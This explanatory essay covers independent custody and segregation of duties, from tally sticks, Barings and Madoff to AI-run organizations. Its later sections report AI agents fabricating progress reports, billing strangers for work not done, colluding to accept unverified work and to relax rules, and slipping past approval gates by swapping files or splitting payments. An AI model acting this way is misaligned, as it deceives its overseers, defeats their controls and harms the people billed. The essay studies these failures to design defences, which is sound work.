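# Independent custody and segregation of duties: keeping key facts beyond the reporter's control

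## How a fact can be placed beyond the reporter's control

Independent custody and segregation of duties are two old ways of making an organization's statements about itself checkable. In independent custody, an outside party holds the organization's assets or keeps its own record of them. In segregation of duties, different people authorize a transaction, record it, hold the asset and check the result. Both are common in banking, fund management, auditing and public administration. They work because a report is much easier to check when someone its writer cannot overrule holds or records some of the facts in it.

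The *reporter* is the person or organization whose statements about itself need checking. The *verifier* is the owner, client, auditor or regulator who checks them. A *custodian* holds assets for their owner and keeps its own record of them.

A reporter that holds the assets, keeps the books and writes the report can make all three support the same false claim. If a verifier compares the report with the books, a match is weak evidence because the reporter wrote both. If the verifier asks to see the assets, the reporter decides what to show. Bernard Madoff's investment fund worked this way, with the manager also acting as custodian, and the crypto exchange FTX had access to its customers' money.

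### A treasurer and her bank

A treasurer reports that her organization has 1,000,000 in cash, and her ledger shows the same amount. The bank's record of the account shows 600,000.

The bank's figure takes precedence over the ledger's for reasons beyond the bank's honesty. Money in a bank account is a debt that the bank owes its customer, and the bank pays out according to its own record. If the organization tries to spend 700,000 tomorrow, the payment will fail, whatever total the ledger shows. The treasurer can lower the bank's figure by spending, which leaves a line in the bank's record for each payment, but she can't raise it by editing the ledger.

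Records can differ because of delays or honest mistakes, so accountants use *reconciliation*, which means comparing two separately kept records of the same thing and explaining every difference. The ledger might include a deposit of 25,000 that reached the bank after closing time. The verifier can cross it off when it appears in the bank's record the next morning, which leaves 375,000 unexplained.

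Suppose the organization now buys a better ledger, with numbered entries, time stamps and software that exposes any later edit. A treasurer can still enter a fictitious receipt of 400,000 on the first day, and the entry will be numbered, time-stamped and unaltered even though the money never arrived. Because the software checks only for changes to the entry, it cannot show whether the cash was received.

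Auditing rules reflect this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of US public companies. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence from inside the company alone, and evidence that the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly. It adds that more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence". The verifier still needs a good ledger to compare with the bank's record, and without one has little chance of tracing where the 375,000 went.

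### The split tally

The Exchequer, the English royal treasury, had a cheap device for this problem by the middle of the twelfth century. When a sheriff, who collected the king's revenue in a county, paid money in, officials cut notches for the sum into a stick, usually of hazel. *Exchequer Tallies* (Jenkinson, 1911) quotes the medieval rules for the width of each notch: a palm for £1,000, a thumb for £100, a little finger for £20, and a grain of ripe barley for £1. The officials then split the stick lengthwise through the notches, so that both halves recorded the same sum. The payer took the larger half, the stock, as his receipt, and the Exchequer kept the smaller half, the foil. According to *Exchequer of Receipt*, The National Archives' catalogue entry for the surviving sticks, the payer kept his half until the yearly account cleared his debt.

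Someone holding one half of a split tally stick could cut an extra notch in it, but he could not cut the same notch in the half that someone else held. He also could not make a new pair, because wood splits unevenly and, as Hampshire Cultural Trust's *Inscribed wooden tally stick* explains, only the two original halves would fit together.

In 1297 a sheriff gave William de Brochose 60 shillings in cash to take to the Exchequer, along with a tally for 5 marks (66 shillings and 8 pence) that the sheriff had already paid. De Brochose kept the cash and cut another 60 shillings into the tally, so that it showed 126 shillings and 8 pence. The Exchequer's foil would still have shown the old sum. He was found out and imprisoned for a year and a day. Jenkinson calls such frauds hopeless "if the Exchequer did its duty". That condition matters because the foil was of no use unless an official compared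 it with the stock.

The tally also bound the Exchequer. In another case from the same period, a piece of a foil with a few pence notched on it broke off at the Exchequer, and the ruling required the foil to be mended.

The sheriff and the Exchequer each held half of the tally. The sheriff wanted the largest possible figure on it, while the Exchequer did not want to credit him with more than he had paid. Their opposed interests made the tally reliable, as neutrality does for a bank's records. For three-sided deals, a tally could be split into three parts, as Skambraks describes in *Tally sticks as media of knowledge*. The Exchequer kept cutting tallies until October 1826.

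### Five conditions

For an outside record to settle a question about a report, five things have to be true.

1. An independent party holds the asset or makes the record.
2. The reporter cannot change the record alone.
3. The record reaches the verifier by *direct delivery*, without passing through the reporter's hands.
4. Someone compares it with the report.
5. The outside records are *complete*: they cover every place where the asset, debt or activity could be.

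The treasurer's case shows how each one can fail while the other four hold. If her brother owns the bank, the record is outside the organization in name only. In its guidance on experts whom a company employs, the PCAOB lists jobs, money, ownership, contracts and family as ties that can let the company sway the expert's findings. The same ties would undermine a custodian's independence.

The second condition includes the word "alone" because a treasurer with an accomplice inside the bank can still obtain a false balance. The arrangement makes the lie harder to carry out, because a second party now has to join in and take the risk.

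Whether a fact stays beyond the reporter's control often depends on whether the evidence goes directly to the auditor. If the treasurer downloads the bank statement and emails it to the auditor, the treasurer may alter it first, and the PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in spotting forged documents. For fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, according to PCAOB (2025), auditors must examine how a company received and handled any outside electronic information that it passes on to them. They must also test either the information itself for changes or the company's controls over it. Bypassing the company is cleaner. In a procedure called confirmation, the auditor writes to the bank and the bank writes back. According to the Federal Register (2023), the PCAOB's newer standard on confirmation requires auditors to confirm cash that third parties hold or to get the evidence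 directly from the outside source. A document on the website of the SEC, the US securities regulator, mentions enforcement actions over auditors' failure to keep control of the confirmation process.

In a failure of comparison, nobody checks the report against the independent record. The bank's record in the auditor's file might show 600,000 while the report gives 1,000,000. The PCAOB requires an auditor who finds a conflict between two sources to do whatever work is necessary to resolve it, but this helps only if somebody notices the conflict.

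Completeness is probably the hardest to satisfy. Suppose the treasurer truthfully reports 600,000 but leaves out a loan of 300,000 from a second bank. The first bank's confirmation is accurate but doesn't reveal the loan. Auditors distinguish *existence*, which is whether the things in the report are real, from *completeness*, which is whether the report includes everything that belongs in it. A verifier can test existence by making the reporter name a holder for each asset and then asking that holder. But if the reporter hides a debt, the verifier has no lender's name to start from.

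The Exchequer's foils recorded what a sheriff had paid in, but not what he had collected in the county and kept. Private tallies narrowed this gap. At Letcombe, a manor of the Abbot of Cluny, tenants received tallies made out against the reeve, the local officer who collected their payments. A tenant could show his tally to the abbot's receiver, and the reeve then had to answer for the money. Because every payer held a record, the reeve could no longer choose which payments to report.

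### Checks built in and checks made afterwards

Some checks are part of an organization's routine and operate whether or not anyone is suspicious, while others depend on someone coming later to inspect. The Exchequer had both kinds. *The Dialogue concerning the Exchequer*, a late twelfth-century handbook by the senior official Richard son of Nigel, describes them side by side.

Money came first to the lower Exchequer. Each chest there had two locks with different keys, carried by two knights, one for each of the royal chamberlains, so neither knight could open a chest alone. A strap with the treasurer's seal on it ran around each chest. At Easter and Michaelmas the sheriffs came before the upper Exchequer to account for what they owed, and an officer compared each sheriff's tally with the Exchequer's half. This later check could work because the tally stick had been split months earlier and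 one half kept out of the sheriff's reach.

An inspector can check only against evidence that exists, and if the reporter produced all of it, even a skilled inspector can verify little. Watching people work is of limited help. The PCAOB warns that an observation is evidence only about the moment it was made, and that people may work differently when an auditor is watching. Inspection's one advantage is that an inspector can ask about things the designers never thought of.

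A built-in check can also be weaker than it looks. At the upper Exchequer, three scribes wrote parallel rolls of the accounts, and comparing the rolls made slips easy to correct. But the second and third scribes copied the treasurer's scribe, so a false entry in his roll would pass into theirs. The real protection was a rule that let the chancellor's clerk challenge the treasurer's wording and, if the treasurer refused to change it, let the chancellor accuse him before the barons.

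The chests also show the difference between holding an asset and only recording it. The treasurer's clerk wrote down how much money had arrived, from whom and why, so a verifier could work out how much should be in the chest. The knights with the keys could stop someone from taking the money. A bank both holds and records a depositor's money. A party that only records can vouch only for what it has seen or heard.

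*'Score it upon my taille'* (Moore, 2013) traces how tallies later changed from receipts for cash paid into the treasury to instructions that a royal official should pay somebody else. An entry of July 1444 credits two customs collectors at Chichester with £7, although they had paid nothing in. The Crown owed money to Lord Bourchier, and a tally in the form of a receipt entitled him to collect it from them. A note in the margin of the roll disclosed this, so there was no deception, but two matching halves no longer proved that any silver had reached Westminster.

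Sound records did not protect lenders to the Crown from default. Their tallies "could hardly be forged", Norman (1902) wrote in *Exchequer Annuity Tallies*. Charles II still stopped paying the loans behind them in 1672, and by Norman's account this ruined half the bankers in London.

### When AI systems write the records

An *AI-run organization* is one in which AI systems make most operating decisions and write most internal records and reports. The examples so far are small, and most are experiments. In San Francisco, the startup Andon Labs put $100,000 in an account, gave an AI agent called Luna a debit card and had it run a shop with three human employees. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget* reports that another startup, Skyfall AI, wants to buy a software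 or e-commerce company for up to $1 million and install an AI as chief executive. The AI would gradually take over pricing, marketing, customer service, operations and finance, with the aim of doubling revenue in six months. The same system would then have a revenue target and run the finance department that counts the revenue. Skyfall's technology chief thinks humans should stay accountable to some extent.

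The treasurer's problem is worse with AI agents, because they may also write every internal record of what they did. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI, which the journalist Evan Ratliff set up with AI agents in nearly all the jobs. Its technology chief, an agent called Ash, once reported in detail a 40% improvement in mobile performance when nobody had done any development work. Ratliff's impression was that the agents made up about 10% of what they told him, but he did not measure it.

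Once an agent at HurumoAI had made something up, the invention stayed in its memory, and the agent later recalled it as fact. A human treasurer who falsifies a ledger knows the true figure and has to keep it separate from the false one, which is difficult, and investigators sometimes catch her because of it. An agent that reads its own fabrication back as history has no separate true figure to reveal by mistake, and its later reports will agree with its memory without any further intent to deceive. A verifier who questioned the agent or searched its files would get a consistent answer.

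Forging a year of invoices, emails and minutes that all agree with each other used to take a long time and often several people, any of whom might reveal the forgery. A language model can now produce them in an afternoon, so agreement among internal documents, which was never strong evidence, is even weaker in an organization that uses one.

Records held by outside parties can confirm some facts without relying on the reporter, but not all. When Bottleneck Labs, a small startup, had the model GPT-5.6 Sol run an app business for 24 hours, the agent's money sat in a checking account and on a virtual card. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* gives the balance as $350.00 at the start and $250.50 at the end. A verifier could get such figures from the bank and the card company without asking the agent. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs reports that in a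 later trial, an agent running on the model Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000, through the payment company Stripe, for work it had not done. The experimenters voided the invoices at once. Stripe's records could show that the agent had sent the invoices, but a verifier would have had to ask the strangers whether it had done any of the work.

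## Segregation of duties inside one organization

At the lower Exchequer, the treasurer's clerk wrote down what came in while two knights held the keys to the chests. A modern finance office splits the work further, into four functions. *Authorizing* a transaction means deciding that it may go ahead. *Recording* means entering it in the books. *Holding* means having the money or goods, or the power to move them. *Checking* means comparing the books with the assets and investigating any differences.

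The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also sets their internal control rules. The latest edition, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), applies from fiscal year 2026. It tells managers to divide the four functions among different people so that "no one individual controls all key aspects of a transaction or event". Read strictly, that wording would let one person hold three of the functions, although in practice two are enough to commit fraud. Each of the six possible pairs allows a different fraud.

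| One person does both | What she can do |
|---|---|
| Authorizing and recording | Invent a supplier, approve its invoice and enter the purchase. The cashier pays because the papers agree. |
| Authorizing and holding | Approve a payment to herself and send it. The bookkeeper records an approved expense. |
| Authorizing and checking | Buy from her brother's firm at twice the market price, then review the purchase and pass it. |
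| Recording and holding | Pocket one customer's payment and hide the gap by crediting the next customer's payment to the first one's account. |
| Recording and checking | Book sales that never happened to earn a bonus, then sign off the comparison with the bank's record. |
| Holding and checking | Take goods from the warehouse, then do the annual count and report that nothing has gone. |

Bookkeeping and holding cash are probably the most dangerous duties to combine, because the bookkeeper can make the books agree with whatever she has left in the till. Accountants call the scheme in the table *lapping*. She has to keep it going, because she needs a later payment to cover each one she steals, and it is often discovered when she takes a holiday and somebody else opens the post.

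A two-person office cannot assign four roles to four different people. GAO tells managers to design other controls when they have too few staff to separate duties. For example, the owner of a small shop might open the bank statements herself.

### The rule in computer systems

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, *separation of privilege*, is that a lock that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than a lock that needs one. The owner can keep the keys in different places and make different people, programs or organizations responsible for them, so a single accident, deception or disloyal keyholder is not enough to expose what the lock protects. The paper's example is a bank's safe-deposit box. In a computer, the keys can be any two conditions that the system requires before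 it grants access. Cryptographers can also split a single digital key among several people.

Requiring two keys controls who gets in, but a bookkeeper authorized to use the accounts can still enter incorrect figures. David Clark and David Wilson addressed this problem in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military systems of the time mainly protected secrets, whereas Clark and Wilson wanted to protect a company's accounts from false entries.

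In their model, users never touch important data directly. The data, such as account balances, are *constrained data items*, and only approved programs, the *transformation procedures*, may change them. Someone has to certify that each procedure leaves valid data valid: a transfer program must take from one account exactly what it adds to another. Other programs, the *integrity verification procedures*, test whether the data are valid at a given moment. The system also keeps a list of triples, each naming a user, a procedure and the data on which that user may run it, and refuses anything that is not on the list. A purchasing department might have these:

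- (Ana, approve order, purchase orders)
- (Ben, record delivery, stock records)
- (Chloe, pay invoice, supplier accounts)

The computer enforces the list of triples without checking whether they separate the duties. If somebody gave Ana a triple like Chloe's, the system would let her both approve an order and pay for it. A security officer therefore has to certify that the triples, taken together, keep the duties separate. Every procedure must also write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did, and no one may run a procedure they certified.

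Under *static* separation, nobody may ever have two conflicting roles. *Dynamic* separation lets a clerk have both roles but not use both on the same transaction. For example, she can enter one payment and approve another that her colleague entered. This lets two people do work that would otherwise need more staff, but the system has to record who handled each payment. Two clerks who regularly approve each other's entries also have both the opportunity and a reason to collude. A weaker version only stops a user from activating both roles in one session, so a clerk can enter a payment, log out, log back in and approve it.

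Dynamic rules were in commercial use early on. Nash and Poland describe one that the mechanisms in the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers could not implement alone. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separated duties under a policy they thought sensible. The product broke the rules of Clark and Wilson's 1987 model, so that model is evidently not the only workable design.

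### Barings Bank

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995. Nick Leeson, general manager of its futures business in Singapore, ran both trading and the settlement office, which books each trade, confirms it with the exchange and pays what is due. He therefore both authorized transactions and controlled the record of them.

Leeson hid his losses in an account numbered 88888, which he opened in July 1992. As a trader, he made deals between that account and the bank's legitimate accounts. As head of settlement, he then had staff rebook the deals at different prices, so that profits appeared in the legitimate accounts and losses in 88888. He also had a computer consultant change the reporting software, which removed the account's trades from most of the daily reports to London. Clark and Wilson's rule that nobody may both certify a program and run it is meant to prevent this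 kind of abuse.

The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision, which investigated the collapse, put the hidden losses at £2 million at the end of 1992, £23 million at the end of 1993, £208 million at the end of 1994 and £827 million by the time the bank failed. Managers in London believed that Leeson had made a profit of about £28 million in 1994.

Some separation existed. The exchange demanded deposits against Leeson's positions, and most of the cash for them had to come from London, so he did not hold the money. But London sent hundreds of millions of pounds without matching his requests to the positions they were supposed to cover. The bank's internal auditors visited Singapore in the summer of 1994 and warned that Leeson could override the controls because he ran both offices. They recommended that he give up settlement, but he was still running both offices when the bank failed.

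A settlement manager who did not report to Leeson would probably have ended the fraud early, because the exchange's own records included account 88888 and anyone reconciling them would have had to ask whose it was. Leeson's clerks handled the false bookings. They had separate jobs but took orders from him, so dividing the work in Singapore gave no protection against the fraud.

### How likely two people are to collude

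GAO concedes that segregation cannot rule out fraud, because two or more employees may act together. How much protection is left depends on how their choices are related. Suppose each of two role-holders would join a fraud with probability p, and their choices have correlation r. The probability that both join is

P(both) = p² + r p(1 − p)

If the two choices were independent, the probability that both are yes would be p². Correlation between them adds the correlation multiplied by p(1 − p), the variance of each yes-or-no choice.

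If p = 0.05 and the two people choose independently (r = 0), both join with probability 0.0025, so splitting the job makes fraud 20 times less likely than leaving it with one person. Even a weak link of r = 0.1 raises the probability to about 0.007, nearly three times as high. At r = 0.5 it is about 0.026, and the split only roughly halves the risk. At r = 1 it is 0.05, and the second person adds no protection against fraud.

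Correlation also affects whether a clerk dares to ask a colleague to collude. If one clerk is willing, the chance that her colleague is willing too is p + r(1 − p). If their choices are independent, she faces a 95% chance of refusal, and her colleague may perhaps report her to the manager. At r = 0.5, the chance of refusal falls to 47.5%.

A shared boss, a shared bonus scheme or ten years in the same room can all raise r. Opposed interests lower it, as they did for the sheriff and the Exchequer. For p = 0.05, the lowest r can go is about −0.053, and at that value the two never join the same fraud. Clark and Wilson suggested another remedy, which is to choose at random who performs each step, so that two people planning a fraud would be assigned to the same transaction only by chance.

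The formula treats p as fixed, but a large enough bribe will raise it. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) works out how an owner should respond. The owner employs a worker and a supervisor. Output depends on the worker's effort and on how easy the job is, which the worker knows and the owner doesn't. Sometimes the supervisor obtains proof of how easy the job is. She can hide the proof but cannot forge it. When the job is easy, the worker wants the owner to believe it is hard, because the worker can then do less for the same pay. He will share that gain with the supervisor if she hides the proof.

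Tirole shows that the owner can do no better than to write contracts that leave no room for such a bargain. The owner must pay the supervisor at least as much for producing the proof as the worker would pay her to hide it. Because this is expensive, the owner also reduces what the worker can gain from hiding it, by demanding less output from someone who claims without proof that the job is hard. Preventing collusion thus means paying more in wages or accepting less output. A checker on a flat salary who can hide a theft of 1,000,000 has little reason to turn down half of it, and few firms would offer her that much for reporting it, so it is usually cheaper to limit how much any one transaction can move.

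### When AI agents fill the roles

An AI-run organization could quickly assign the four functions to four agents. But if the agents are copies of one model, they share their training, so an argument that persuades the approving agent to approve a bad payment will probably also persuade the checking agent to pass it. In that case r is high even if the agents never communicate.

Shared memory makes this worse. If a recording agent stores something it made up as fact, as happened at HurumoAI, a checking agent that reads the same memory will find it confirmed. Saltzer and Schroeder also described the principle of *least common mechanism*, that designers should have users share as little as possible because anything shared is a possible path for information between them. Agents are hard to separate in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages during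 an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. An administrator who writes the instructions for all four agents also has the same power over them that Leeson had over his clerks.

In a game devised by Shi and colleagues in 2026 to test how agents check each other over a long period, two agents each inspect a piece of code and report whether it has a bug, and each then accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only on the basis of the other's complete log. The logs run to at least 2,000 characters, but the agents can exchange only two rounds of 200 characters, so the only verdict that obeys the rule is to reject. However, an agent earns points when its verdict matches whether the other did the job correctly, and accepting without the log usually earns points. *PROVE* (2026), a paper on training agents out of this behaviour, reports that the work was correct in 87% of episodes.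 Across ten models, agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs. In the published runs of one model, Qwen3.6, 98 of 100 agents wrote themselves a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it.

Researchers call this collusion, but it doesn't require an agreement. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found no explicit agreements among agents running on GPT-6-Luna. Responding to the same reward was enough to align both agents' choices.

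Cahyono tested what would break pairs' habit of accepting each other's unverified work. The experiment saved 45 histories, 15 from each of three models, at the point where a pair had done this twice, and then resumed each history with one thing changed. Pairs that were told the rewards had stopped still accepted each other's work in 56% of episodes for GPT-6-Luna, 100% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. A penalty with an audit message naming the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's rate from 83% to 19%, but DeepSeek's stayed at 82% and Gemini's at 86%.

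Companies sometimes rotate staff to break up collusion, so Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a new one. The newcomer never accepted unverified work when the reward was off, but began to do so when it was on. Using a different model for the newcomer helped little, as collusion still returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every history. This suggests using a checker that starts each review with no memory of the agent it is checking, a control that no employer can apply to people. *PROVE* objects that restricting memory removes what makes agents useful over long tasks. That is a serious drawback for an agent running a business, but probably a smaller one for an agent that only reviews payments.

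Repairing the channel so that complete logs fit through it also worked. The former colluders then accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Much of the problem had come from a rule that nobody could follow, and human clerks given such a rule would probably cut corners too.

Reading agents' messages is an unreliable way to detect collusion. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion among agents, distinguishes collusion that researchers induce through prompts from collusion visible in agents' actions. Agents can attempt to collude with almost no effect on their actions, which the paper calls "collusion-on-paper", and they can also collude unprompted. A monitor therefore has to compare agents' messages with their subsequent actions.

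### Permissions the agents cannot change

Security engineers can reasonably reply that if something outside the agents enforces their permissions, an agent with no access to the payment system cannot pay anyone, whatever it has agreed with the others. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) recommends that the model do the task while a separate layer with access to the organization's actual state decides whether each action complies with policy.

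In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured how much separating duties helps. The design has a planner that drafts an action, a policy gate that approves or rejects it, an executor that carries out only approved actions, and an auditor that reviews the log on a schedule. The gate applies the same fixed rules regardless of which model made the request. With no controls, disguised attacks, such as commands that reach a protected file by an unusual path, succeeded 98.3% of the time. The four-role design cut this to 30.8%, and adding the operating system's sandbox, which limits what a program can change, cut it to 7.7%. The full arrangement also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks.

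For comparison, Jing told three models to require explicit approval before anything dangerous and let them judge the cases themselves. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash let through 56 of the same 59. Even if both models had to approve every action, at least 50 attacks would have passed, however little their errors overlapped. Jing also counted an attack as let through when a model asked for confirmation, on the assumption that an agent working alone would grant its own request. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, multiple agents can similarly approve their own requests "by routing through each other", which humans cannot do.

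Jing's tests also exposed gaps in the gate. An early version approved a description of the action without tying the approval to the file that would run, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and execute something else. Jing fixed this by binding each approval to the exact bytes and making it valid only once. The log also lost 31% of its records when eight processes wrote to it at the same time, which Jing fixed by adding a lock. The experiments ran on a single machine and did not cover collusion between agents.

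Colluding agents cannot bribe a fixed gate, but they can still use every permission they have between them. If a human must release any payment above 10,000, two agents can move 50,000 in six smaller payments unless the gate also checks the total. A limit on amounts also won't catch a false invoice for 4,000 that one agent writes and another approves. To catch it, the gate would have to check whether the goods arrived, and if it relies on a stock record kept by a third agent, the fraud can still succeed if that agent joins in.

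Jing stores digital fingerprints of the gate and its rules where the agent cannot reach them, so any later change by the agent would be detectable. An administrator with access to both the rules and the fingerprints could replace them together without being detected. These controls let a company's owner restrain her agents, but a client or regulator checking the owner needs evidence stored where her administrator cannot change it.

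## Madoff's fund: when the manager is also the custodian

On 11 December 2008 the SEC charged Bernard Madoff and his firm, Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities, with running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing investors with new investors' money. He pleaded guilty the following March, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison. ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades* puts the size of the scheme at $65 billion, including profits Madoff had invented.

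### One firm wrote all the paper

Madoff's firm was a well-known *market maker*, a dealer that stands ready to buy shares from other brokers or sell shares to them. It also managed money for clients, who authorized Madoff to choose their trades. The firm claimed to carry out those trades as the clients' broker and to hold the shares as their custodian.

If a manager uses an outside broker and an outside custodian, he can't easily invent a purchase of 10,000 shares, because the broker would send no trade confirmation and the shares wouldn't appear on the custodian's statement. Madoff's staff produced both documents, so they could make them agree. US rules allowed an adviser's own firm to act as custodian, and the SEC added conditions in 2009. An SEC examination module from July 2008, five months before the collapse, noted that clients who receive no statement from an independent third party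 cannot detect errors or fraud in their accounts.

Madoff described his strategy as *split-strike conversion*, which meant buying shares in large US companies and using options on a share index to limit both gains and losses. Other investors knew the strategy well, but none could get returns as steady as his.

A competent auditor of Madoff's firm would have asked for outside evidence that the shares existed. The firm's auditor was Friehling & Horowitz, which had one working accountant, who pleaded guilty to fraud charges in 2009. *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and the Need for Regulatory Reform* (2011), from the House Committee on Financial Services, records Congressman Paul Kanjorski comparing the auditor to a mouse examining an elephant. The SEC had received two complaints questioning the auditor's independence, but its examiners looked into neither.

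### The depository's figure

After the collapse, the SEC's inspector general hired FTI Consulting to work out what examiners from OCIE, the SEC's inspection office, would have found if they had asked outsiders for records. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) reports the results. FTI's most damaging comparison used records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central securities depository, which records how many shares each member bank or broker holds. Madoff's firm had an account there.

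FTI chose 14 large stocks and one date, 26 January 2005. On that day DTC's records showed 90,200 shares of those stocks in the firm's account. The trade confirmations the firm had sent to one client, the investment fund Fairfield Sentry, implied that Fairfield alone owned 35,682,300, almost 400 times as many. The confirmations gave positions only for 31 January, so FTI reversed the trades listed between the two dates to get the figure for the 26th.

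If Madoff had been honest, the depository's figure would have been larger than Fairfield's. The firm's account should have contained

D = F + C + M

where F is Fairfield's shares, C is the shares of all other clients and M is the stock that the firm held for its market-making business. None of the three can be negative, so D must be at least as large as F. FTI thought that most of the 90,200 shares belonged to the market-making business, in which case the clients may have owned none at all.

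An examiner could have made this comparison without a full list of clients, because a shortfall against one client is enough to show that something is wrong. That would have helped with Madoff, who first told examiners that he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". His firm had given the examiners the Fairfield confirmations in 2005, so they needed only DTC's figures for the comparison.

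DTC's records could not rule out shares held elsewhere. FTI concluded that shares from genuine US trades would have appeared in the DTC account, because Madoff's firm was the clients' custodian. FTI expected that an examiner who saw the gap would have asked foreign custodians, such as Barclays, whether they held the rest.

The date also mattered because, according to the confirmations, Fairfield's entire portfolio was in US Treasury bills on some days. An examiner who asked DTC about shares on one of those days would have found few or none, as Madoff's papers implied. Treasury bills were harder to trace because depositories in several countries could hold them, some of them outside the SEC's supervision.

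### Counting the trades

The depository test would not have worked on the Kingate funds, another group of Madoff's clients. Their statements for March 2005 listed purchases and sales of 44 stocks in a single day, with every position closed by evening, so the funds claimed no overnight holdings that anyone could check.

FTI instead added up the purchases and sales on the statements for 14 of the 44 stocks over the four trading days from 10 to 15 March, and compared the totals with the trades that Madoff's firm had reported to NASDAQ. For every stock on every day, the volume on the Kingate statements was between 2 and 12 times the volume the firm had reported for all its business. On 14 March, the statements listed purchases and sales totaling 1,643,600 Oracle shares, while the firm had reported trading about 136,850.

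Madoff's own firm had submitted the NASDAQ reports, but FTI got a similar result when it repeated the test with data from the National Securities Clearing Corporation, which settles trades between US brokers. Those records are harder for one firm to falsify because each trade involves a second broker.

The volume test had one serious gap. Madoff told examiners that he traded for institutional clients in Europe before the US markets opened, and the US data left out European trades. The London exchange opened at 4:00 a.m. New York time, four hours before NASDAQ's system began accepting trade reports at 8:00. Few people traded large US stocks in those hours, so FTI thought it unlikely that Madoff could have traded several hundred thousand shares of each stock every day. This made his story implausible, but only European brokers, exchanges or regulators could have disproved it. The US figures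 would have given the SEC a good reason to ask them.

### Why nobody made the comparison

The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, told the Senate that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009). The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations in response. It did not verify his trading through an independent third party in any of them, though it came close several times.

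In 1992 examiners sought DTC's records but got them from Madoff rather than directly from DTC. Kotz thought there was "an excellent chance" that a request to DTC itself would have exposed the fraud that year.

In 2003 a hedge fund manager complained that Madoff did not seem to be trading options in the volumes he claimed. Examiners in Washington drafted a letter, dated 17 December, requesting trading data from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which then regulated US brokers. They never sent it, and later said the data would have taken too long to review. FTI based its own request on that draft.

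In 2005, Madoff told examiners in the SEC's New York office that Barclays cleared trades for his brokers in London. The office asked Barclays to report all trading by Fairfield, Kingate and any account that Madoff controlled. Barclays replied that his firm had a recently opened account with no recent activity, and that its own British securities affiliate also did business with a Madoff company. The trades Madoff claimed might still have gone through the affiliate, but nobody at the SEC contacted it to find out. The examiners later testified that their supervisor had not shown them Barclays' reply.

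The 2006 investigation followed a complaint titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", which listed about 30 warning signs. Investigators asked the NASD whether Madoff had options positions on a particular date and learned that he had none, but did not pursue the matter. They also drafted a letter to European firms he might have traded with, but decided not to send it. Madoff gave the SEC his DTC account number and, ABA Journal reports, expected a call to the depository to expose him by Monday morning: "I thought it was the end, game over." Truthout's *Ponzi Schemer Madoff Describes SEC Investigator as an Idiot* quotes him as saying that DTC's records would have shown only his market-making position. Madoff is a convicted fraudster, so his account of the case deserves caution, but this part agrees with FTI's figures.

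Ordinary weaknesses in the SEC's work explain most of this. The teams were inexperienced and concentrated on *front-running*, in which a broker trades for itself ahead of its customers' orders. An examiner can look for front-running in a firm's trades without checking whether the trades took place. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, the agency's specialists in investment advisers would have known to verify custody, but nobody brought them in. For a time, two offices ran nearly identical examinations, and one learned of the other from Madoff. One team also feared legal liability if it contacted his clients.

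The brokers' regulator inspected Madoff's brokerage at least every other year from 1989, as Congressman Spencer Bachus told the House Committee on Financial Services, but had no authority over the advisory business, where the fraud was. Madoff registered that business with the SEC only in 2006, and the SEC did not examine it afterwards.

Kotz found no evidence that personal or financial ties to Madoff had influenced the SEC's work, even though a former official had married Madoff's niece. The fraud survived for years without an accomplice at the regulator. FTI recommended that examiners check a sample of trades or balances with outsiders whenever they face a specific allegation of fraud, and the SEC's inspection office agreed. That would have caught Madoff, because people had complained about him repeatedly, but it would do less against a fraud that nobody has reported.

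### Feeder funds and their custodians

Much of Madoff's money came through *feeder funds*, which collect money from investors and pass it to another manager. Fairfield, Kingate and Herald were feeder funds. *Op risk data* describes Herald as a Cayman Islands entity that pooled smaller investments and directed them to Madoff.

These funds used well-known outside firms. HSBC's Luxembourg unit, for example, was custodian and administrator to several of them, according to City AM's *HSBC makes $1.1bn provision after Madoff fraud ruling*. An administrator keeps a fund's books and calculates what its shares are worth. An investor who saw a global bank named as custodian could reasonably assume that the bank held the assets. But the bank had appointed Madoff's firm as *sub-custodian*, to hold the assets on its behalf, so custody no longer provided an independent check on Madoff's reports.

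Suppose Madoff's staff invented a purchase of 100,000 shares for such a fund. The firm would send a confirmation, the bank would enter the shares in its books, and the administrator would count them in the fund's value. If the fund's auditor asked the bank what the fund owned, the bank could answer from its own records, which were based on Madoff's confirmation. The investor would then have figures from the fund, the bank and the auditor that agreed because they all came from Madoff's firm.

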